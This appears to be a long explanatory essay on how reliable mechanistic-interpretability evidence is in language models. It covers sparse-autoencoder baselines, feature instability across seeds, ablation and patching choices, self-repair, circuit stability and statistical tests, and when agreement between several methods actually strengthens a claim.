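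Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used a Llama model to describe and test 100 features from each autoencoder. The results for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but were further apart in the smallest ones.

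In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, and interpretability fell to about chance. The score can therefore detect when activations have no consistent relation to the text, but it can't separate structure the model learned from structure that was already in the text and remains when the weights are random.

Most features from random networks were simple. One responded to the word "trainers" and another to "small". Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. Entropy is low when a feature responds to only one or two tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. Entropy alone isn't enough, because features from the noise control had high entropy and made no sense. But features that responded to many different tokens and could still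 be described accurately were characteristic of the trained models. Looking for such features is a more useful test than the average score, though Heap and colleagues call it preliminary.

### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another the encoder did, so that chance largely decided which texts activated which feature. A third version allowed the directions to move, provided that their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

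The third version came close to a normal autoencoder on every measure. Its explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85, and its interpretability score was 0.88 against 0.90. It also matched the normal autoencoder on an editing test, in which researchers change features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot establish from the usual metrics that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

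The conclusion is reasonable, but "random" overstates how constrained this version was. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 36% of its squared length outside the starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Two measures do separate learned directions from random ones. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

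In single-feature probing, researchers pick the one feature that best distinguishes, say, positive from negative reviews, and train a probe on it. An autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as a normal autoencoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept by chance. Someone who searches a dictionary that large for a feature that tracks the repeated name in the indirect-object task should therefore expect to find a fairly good one, whether or not the model has a variable for that name.

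Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them autoencoders could recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs they tested reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design found only 3 of the 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may not carry over. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well with the wrong features.

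### Features that depend on the random seed

If an autoencoder finds the model's own units, a second one trained the same way should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features in Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

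Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher with a single autoencoder could easily have taken it for a unit of the model. Smaller dictionaries and an older design with a different sparsity penalty produced more overlap, so the instability depends partly on the instrument's settings.

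In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none, and the first group was larger. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, since the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match.

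The unstable features were also less important. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. Descriptions of unstable features tended to concern surface details, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

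Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features covered. Different runs seem to divide it along different axes, so a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about any single feature in it. The S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small, and anyone who claims that one feature there carries the name to avoid should report how often it reappears with a new seed. A high rate would rule out an accident of initialisation but not the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because a simple regularity in the text could produce the same feature every time.

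### Reading a head's weights

Weight analysis avoids the choice of texts. An attention head compares tokens through its query and key matrices. Before normalisation, the weighting that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on

score(*i*,*j*) = (W_Q *x*(*i*)) · (W_K *x*(*j*)) / √*m*,

where *x* is the residual stream at each token and *m* is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 Small. The two matrices always act together, so researchers can multiply them into one query-key matrix that determines which kinds of token attend to which.

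A researcher can turn an attention head's output-value matrix W_O W_V into a table of tokens by multiplying it by the embedding matrix W_E, which converts tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the residual stream into logits. Each entry of the product W_U W_O W_V W_E is how much attending to a given token raises or lowers a given output token's logit. Large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that the head copies, since attending to a token raises that same token's logit. The researcher can compute the table from the weights without running the model on any text.

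The table can settle questions that attention patterns leave open. The Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in the indirect-object circuit both attend to names, so their attention patterns could be identical, and only their output-value matrices would distinguish copying from suppression. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* therefore requires that the matrix fit the role, in addition to ablation evidence, before a head gets a label such as "name mover". Researchers should also check whether other heads with a similar matrix would qualify for the same label.

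But the simple table becomes less reliable deeper in the network. By the time the stream reaches a head in layer 9, nine layers have added to it, and the vector at "Mary" is no longer the plain vector for that token. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by computing their copy score from the stream after the first MLP layer. The score therefore depends on activations as well as weights, and it omits what the layers between that one and the head contribute. Wang and colleagues also computed the score for an average head as a baseline.

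Another useful baseline would be the same score for an untrained GPT-2 Small. Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting two differences alongside any score S from an instrument:

Δ_random = S − S_random and Δ_arch = S − S_untrained.

The first subtracts the score for random vectors, and the second subtracts the score for the same architecture before training. The site introduces them for interchange interventions, which swap the part of an activation that is thought to carry a variable, but they work equally well for probes, autoencoders and weight measures. A large S with two small differences would mean the instrument gives high scores to almost anything.

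Neither difference can show whether the model uses a structure that training produced. The Backup Name Movers take over when the main Name Movers are disabled, so the model has abilities that it barely uses in an ordinary run. A weight analysis would give the same result for a head whether it was active or inactive. *Evidence Families* identifies this as the main limitation of weight evidence, and probes have the same limitation.

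In the example sentence, a probe might decode "store" from the residual stream at the final token with high selectivity. An autoencoder feature for shops might reappear with every seed and have no counterpart in an untrained network. These results would be good evidence that the model represents where Mary and John went, but that representation could still have no influence on whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John" as the next word.

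## Evidence from intervening on the model

To find out whether GPT-2 Small uses its representation of "store" when it predicts "Mary" or "John", a researcher has to change that representation and check whether the prediction changes. An intervention can therefore show that part of a model affects its output, which probes and weight analysis can't. But it also puts the model into a state that may never occur when the model processes text without intervention, and this causes many of the failure modes described below.

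### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation overwrites a component's output during a run, and the researcher has to decide what to write in its place.

- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero isn't neutral. If a head adds much the same vector to the stream on every text, later layers may depend on it, and removing it can damage the model in ways unrelated to the task.
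- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of texts. It removes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample ablation writes the component's output on one other text. It also keeps what is constant, but it brings in the specific content of the other text.

Mean ablation and resample ablation can give very different results. Suppose a model has to output which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation can reduce its accuracy to chance (33%), while resample ablation can push it towards one particular wrong sport and reduce its accuracy to 0%.

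### Patching and its approximations

Resample ablation is the same operation as activation patching. When a researcher copies component *e*'s output on an altered sentence *x*′ into a run on the original sentence *x*, the effect is

*S*(*e*) = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*)),

where *Y* is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and *M* is *e*'s output on the given sentence. Patching can also run in the opposite direction, with original activations restored in a run on the altered sentence.

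Every later component receives the altered output, so the effect combines many routes through the model. Path patching passes the altered output only along a chosen route, which in the simplest case is a single connection, or edge, between two components. Following whole paths from input to output is even more precise, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

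Even testing single edges is expensive. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two runs of the model per edge per sentence. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how fast *Y* changes as an activation changes:

*S*(*e*) ≈ (*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)) · ∇*Y*(*x*).

This treats *Y* as a straight line between the two activations. If *Y* has levelled off near the original activation, the gradient there is close to zero, and EAP misses an edge that full patching would show to be important. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and the altered input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) reports that EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than EAP circuits,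 although both shared most of their components with circuits found by actual patching. Component overlap is therefore not enough to judge how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### Interchange interventions

Activation patching shows that a component affects the model's output. An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis, that part of an activation carries a particular variable of an algorithm. The researcher replaces that part with its value from another sentence, works out what the algorithm would output with the same change to its variable, and checks whether the model's output matches.

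Suppose the S-Inhibition heads carry the variable "name to avoid". In the example sentence about Mary and John, that name is "John". In a second sentence, Mary gives the drink to Anna, so the name to avoid is "Mary" and the answer is "Anna". If the researcher moves the variable from the second sentence into the first, the model should avoid "Mary" and answer "John". This is a good test because "John" is not the right answer to either sentence. If the model answered "Anna", the swap would have carried over the answer instead of the variable. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sentence pairs on which the model gives the predicted output.

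Researchers often don't know in advance which part of the activation to swap. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent, adjusting a set of directions in activation space until swaps along them give the predicted outputs.

### Testing necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A part of the model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. Miller and colleagues distinguish four experiments by which sentence the model reads and which components the researcher overwrites. A commenter on their LessWrong summary, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, matched these experiments to necessity and sufficiency.

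| Sentence the model reads | Intervention | Result if the claim is true | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses | Necessity |
| Original | Ablate everything else | Performance holds up | Sufficiency |
| Altered | Restore the circuit's original activations | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
| Altered | Restore everything else | Performance stays poor | Necessity |

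Ablating everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a run on the altered sentence. When the researcher restores the circuit, the restored information can also travel through components outside it. Ablating those components prevents this, so it is the better test of whether the circuit can do the task alone.

None of the four is a test of specificity, which requires that removing the part leave other behaviours intact. To test it, a researcher who ablates the Name Movers would also have to measure, for instance, whether GPT-2 Small still matches verbs to their subjects. Interchange interventions don't test it either unless the researcher checks other outputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, count lack of specificity among the main weaknesses of causal interpretations, because intervening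 on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours. They also stress that an intervention may have different effects on similar inputs. In one case they cite, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat-formatted text, but it didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

### How the ablation method changes faithfulness

Wang and colleagues tested whether the indirect-object circuit is sufficient by mean-ablating the heads outside it, and got a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller and colleagues checked how much that score depended on the choice of ablation method.

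Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but ablating only heads leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads in place, including unspecified ones such as those from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all connections outside the circuit, it recovered about 150% of the model's logit difference. This is no better than 87%, because it means the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, so the specified connections leave out something that normally limits the preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a larger overshoot in Pythia 70M, where a circuit's logit difference is 3.48 times that of the full model.

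The indirect-object circuit's score also fell when Miller and colleagues used resample instead of mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. It fell again when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

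The score also depends on whether averaging or division comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then divided. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. But the circuit recovers 50% on the first sentence and 400% on the second, which average to 225%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where some sentences scored above 10,000% and few were close to 100%. The 87% therefore describes the average well but is a poor guide to any one sentence.

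Miller and colleagues argue that part of this variation is legitimate because the ablation helps define the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit must include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next. Mean ablation over the task's sentences leaves that mechanism running, because a name comes next in all of them. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit, but resampling leaves it unchanged, because positions are the same in every text. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one. All three found the correct circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define it and to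 search for it.

The argument explains why a faithfulness score should always be reported with the ablation method and the texts used to compute it. But it doesn't explain all the variation in the scores. Some of that variation is ordinary measurement error, since researchers are still asking the same question about the model whether they average over four sentences or a hundred, and whether they average or divide first.

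### Compensation after removal

Ablation is also an unreliable test of necessity, because the rest of the model can compensate for the part removed. Wang and colleagues saw this when they knocked out the Name Movers, and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

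McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The direct effect is the amount a layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they resample-ablated the layer and let all later layers respond. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. Later layers compensated most when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

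They found that a later attention layer sometimes compensated by increasing its contribution. In other cases, a later MLP layer that normally lowered the preferred answer's logit lowered it less once the ablated attention layer was no longer raising it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the preferred answer's logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

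Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. For several of the models, they used a million tokens from the training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

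Part of the effect needs no other component to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE,

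where *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Almost 60% of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, though nothing has taken over its job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication.

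A small ablation effect can therefore have three explanations. Another component may have replaced the head's function, so the head matters but has a substitute. A later component may normally cancel most of the head's contribution, so the head's net effect was small even in the intact model. Or the result may be a by-product of rescaling. The ablation score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation can.

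Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit discovery is limited, because a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that even a heavily reduced effect stands out. They worry more about borderline components, and about narrow tasks where compensation may be complete, as it nearly is in the indirect-object task. They also found that the Backup Name Movers move names on more varied text even when nothing is ablated, so "backup" describes the heads' role in this task rather than a fixed property. To reduce the artefacts, they recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed, or patching paths instead of whole components.

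### Dormant pathways and flexible maps

Swapping part of an activation is more precise than removing a whole head, but can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (*a*, *b*). The first is +1 or −1 depending on which name occurs twice, but no later component uses it. The second determines the output, but is 0 on every normal text. The model therefore doesn't use this activation to choose a name.

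Now suppose a search returns the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the place where the model stores the name. The first sentence gives (1, 0) and the second gives (−1, 0). Replacing the first activation's component along the diagonal with the second's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The change in the second coordinate changes the output as the hypothesis predicted. The swap uses variation in the first coordinate, which no later computation uses, to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second. A search that rewards successful swaps may prefer such a direction.

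Wu and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. A model may spread a variable over many coordinates, some of which a given later component ignores. They also argued that the illusions reported in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply shows that a direction can't be dismissed just because a later component ignores part of it, although the toy case still shows that a successful swap is not enough to accept one. A researcher can tell the two situations apart by checking whether the coordinate that affects the output varies with the name on normal text, which it never does in the toy case. This check requires reading activations, so another intervention of the same type could not replace it.

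The problem gets worse when the search isn't limited to directions. A researcher may allow any reversible function, however complicated, to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. The activations usually contain enough information to identify the whole sentence, so the function can itself compute which name occurs twice. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if these functions are unrestricted and some fairly mild assumptions hold. They also trained such functions on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task, and the swaps still succeeded.

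A powerful probe that memorises random labels has much the same flaw. A baseline from an untrained copy of the model helps here too. Restricting the map to simple functions also helps, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores its variables in a simple format.

### Stability of discovered circuits

Even when the ablation method is fixed, the result depends on the choice of sentences. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each sentence separately, for the indirect-object task and for Greater-Than, which involves completing a phrase with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A researcher who averages over a small dataset can easily rank the edges in the wrong order.

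One study tested how changing the dataset affects the circuits found, using three tasks and three models: GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking sentences at random with replacement (bootstrapping), and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. The average for the bootstrapped datasets was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges would mean about 72 edges in common. Freshly generated datasets gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799.

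Paraphrasing the sentences changed the circuit less than resampling them did, which seems odd. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the original sentences and repeats others, so it has less variety. The figure for paraphrases also excludes one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, so it isn't directly comparable.

Settings mattered even more. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with only 3 edges in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better. On the indirect-object task, two other settings produced circuits that shared one edge out of 14. But every circuit found for this task in that model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the methods had hardly found a circuit, and the low overlap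 is less informative.

Méloux and colleagues suggest treating a circuit as stable if its average Jaccard similarity under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8, though they call the threshold tentative. Their measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery would score low. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand with path patching, not with EAP, so these figures don't estimate its stability, but they are a reason to measure it.

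### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on an input should carry no information about the full model's score on it.
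- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them in small transformers compiled from known programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
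| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next variable in a code comment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits in GPT-2 Small failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from toy models, did better. Failing the equivalence test may not mean much, because the test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that did 1% worse on every sentence would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the test doesn't detect a departure from the ideal, and a test with too little data may miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

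Two looser tests compare a circuit with random subnetworks. In the first, the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random subnetworks containing up to 90% of the model's edges. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random subnetwork of that size will usually lack some edges the task depends on. In the second, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out an equally large random subnetwork. The docstring circuit passed the second test only when the random subnetworks came from outside the circuit.

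Damage can be a misleading measure. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing every edge in the model with its value from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A likely explanation is that replacing every edge makes the model behave as it normally would on the altered sentence, while replacing only the circuit's edges leaves it with a mixture of values from both sentences. If so, some of the damage attributed to the missing circuit comes from the mixture.

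Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in Greater-Than with little loss of faithfulness. Their results are more consistent with the published circuit containing much of what matters for the task than with it being exactly the part of GPT-2 Small that performs the task.

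### From a good score to a cause

Lin and Liu regard most of these problems as consequences of unstated assumptions. Inferring a mechanism from a patching result requires at least three assumptions: that the circuit includes all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour, that the patch does not open a route that is normally inactive, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question. In the toy case with two coordinates, the second assumption is false but every swap still succeeds, so the perfect score does not reveal the mistake.

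Their proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. Interpretability researchers would have to say in a paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

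One person coded the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit. Six papers discussed some of the relevant assumptions and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but the coder found no test that could have refuted the causal claim. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, and three partly did so. The two that kept validation separate from causal support were both critiques of existing methods.

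In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They classed 19 papers as using a validation score in place of an argument about causes under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 under a permissive one. Their agreement on this was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen one. The finding is firmer for the first ten papers, where the coder searched the main text, but some of the judgements there are harsh. Lin and Liu record no refutation test for Wang and colleagues, who had searched for and found sets of heads that made their circuit and the full model diverge. They also fault the same paper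 for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. So the audits are weak evidence about how common the problem is, but the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on them.

### Errors that interventions share

If mean ablation, path patching and EAP-IG all pick out the same heads, the three results are not fully independent evidence. EAP-IG approximates patching, so agreement between those two mainly shows that the approximation worked. Mean and resample ablation both allow later layers to compensate for an ablated head, so both can underestimate that head's effect.

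A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* argues that ablating many components at once can produce almost any desired result, because a search for a small circuit can pick components whose removal causes errors that cancel out. The circuit then scores well even though it lacks parts the model relies on, and any check that repeats the same ablation will confirm the score. The commenter suggests varying the ablation at random so that the errors no longer cancel reliably.

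The experiments may also use the same sentences and metric. Most experiments on the indirect-object circuit compare sentences in which a name always comes next, and measure the difference between two names' logits. Suppose a head in GPT-2 Small promotes names in general after "gave a drink to", raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. Its output would be much the same on the original and altered sentences, so patching would barely change it. Zero ablation would lower both logits equally, leaving their difference unchanged. Unless the head also influenced later components, none of these experiments would detect it, even if they all agreed.

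## When agreement between instruments strengthens a claim

Agreement between instruments supports a claim only to the extent that the instruments would have disagreed if the claim were false. For example, patching experiments on the indirect-object circuit could all miss a head that promotes names in general, however many of them agreed. Supporting a claim with instruments that have different failure modes is called triangulation, and philosophers and psychologists have debated for decades when it works.

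In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. He warned of false robustness, where the methods look different but share an assumption. His example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they benefit a whole group. The models agreed that group selection would rarely matter, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak.

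### The arithmetic of two positive results

Suppose a researcher gives a mechanistic claim a probability of 0.2 before any tests. Each of two instruments gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

A second positive result strengthens a claim more when it comes from a separate test. Suppose each instrument has a 0.8 chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. Suppose also that the second instrument repeats the first one's result with probability *c* and otherwise gives an independent result. The probability of two positives is then 0.8 × (*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) if the claim is true and 0.2 × (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)) if it is false. With a prior of 0.2, the probability of the claim after two positives is (0.8 + 0.2*c*) / (1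 + *c*).

| Chance *c* that the second result is a repeat | Probability of the claim after two positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

When *c* is 1, the second instrument adds nothing. When *c* is 0.5, its positive result is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with 4 times for an independent instrument. Even slight dependence weakens the evidence considerably. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.1 lowers the probability of the claim by about five points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by less than two.

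Adding instruments can strengthen a claim only up to a limit if they all share a flaw. Suppose that, when the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes every instrument give a positive result. Unanimous agreement is then at most ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim's probability starts at 0.2, no number of agreeing instruments can raise it above about 0.71.

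These numbers are invented, and researchers seldom know the real ones. Mechanistic Validity points out that papers list the heads a method places in a circuit but rarely report how often the method wrongly includes a head. Researchers need that rate to do the calculation for even one instrument.

### Cases where varied evidence confirms less

The table suggests what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, evidence confirms a claim more strongly when its sources are more independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions.

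In a simple version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability *r*, in which case it always gives the right answer. An unreliable instrument answers at random, giving a positive result with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. A researcher can get two positive results from the same instrument or one each from two independent instruments. Dividing the probability of this outcome if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false gives

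- one instrument used twice: 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*²)
- two independent instruments: (1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*))²

If each instrument has a probability *r* = 0.2 of being reliable, and an unreliable one answers at random with a probability *a* = 0.2 of a positive, the likelihood ratio is 7.25 for two positives from the same instrument and 5.06 for one positive from each of two instruments. With a prior of 0.2, the two positives raise the probability of the claim to 0.64 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. An instrument that answers at random would rarely give two positives in a row when *a* is low, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. A positive from a different instrument would not provide this evidence.

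François Claveau objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If an unreliable instrument gives the same answer every time, using it twice is no better than using it once. In the example, a second positive from the same instrument would leave the probability at 0.36, while positives from two independent instruments would still raise it to 0.56. The rule therefore holds again when we compare full independence with full dependence.

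But Claveau also found that it can fail when instruments are only partly independent. Suppose two instruments rest on the same assumption, so that either both are reliable or neither is, but their biases are unrelated when the assumption is false. Their agreement is then also evidence for the assumption. With the same numbers, the probability of the claim rises to 0.64, higher than for two fully independent instruments.

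Interpretability instruments are more like Claveau's biased instruments than random ones. A probe that can memorise labels will do so on every run, and ablating the same heads on the same sentences will cause the same compensation. Repeating an experiment can therefore reveal noise from the choice of sentences or random seed, but not a bias. The exception for partial dependence may also apply. Patching and weight analysis both usually assume that attention heads are the right units. If that is false, both are unreliable, but they may well pick out different heads. Agreement on the same few heads would therefore be some evidence that heads are reasonable units, as long as the two instruments seldom agree by chance.

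Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) proposes a more practical way to judge variety. A new instrument adds something if it can distinguish the claim from a rival explanation of the results so far. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, they might have been alive. Testing more kinds of pollen would have done little to check this, but Brown also tried powdered rock and glass, which jiggled too. These observations were similar to the earlier ones in most respects, but they ruled out the explanation that the particles moved because they were alive. A researcher studying a circuit can use the same approach without estimating *c*, by asking what else could have produced the positive results and which instrument would give a different result if that were the cause.

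### What different families still share

Instruments from different families can be applied to the same text. Wang and colleagues used sentences from their 15 templates, or variations on them, for path patching, attention measurements and behavioural tests. If GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object differently in other kinds of sentence, all these results can agree and still be misleading about how the model does the task in general.

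Instruments can also share an output metric, such as the logit difference, or a unit of analysis. Path patching, attention patterns and copy scores each assign results to single heads, even if two heads perform a function together or one head performs several.

The analyst's hypothesis is harder to vary. The Name Movers' high copy scores are evidence of copying, since an average head scores low, but they measure only copying. If the heads also do something else that matters to the task, a researcher who expects copying may never choose an instrument that would detect it.

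*Evidence Families* gives a reason to expect an intervention and a weight analysis to be more independent than two interventions. It claims that confounds which mislead interventions, such as compensation by backup heads, cannot mislead weight analysis, because weight analysis never runs the model. This is true of compensation, because knocking out the Name Movers doesn't change any head's weights.

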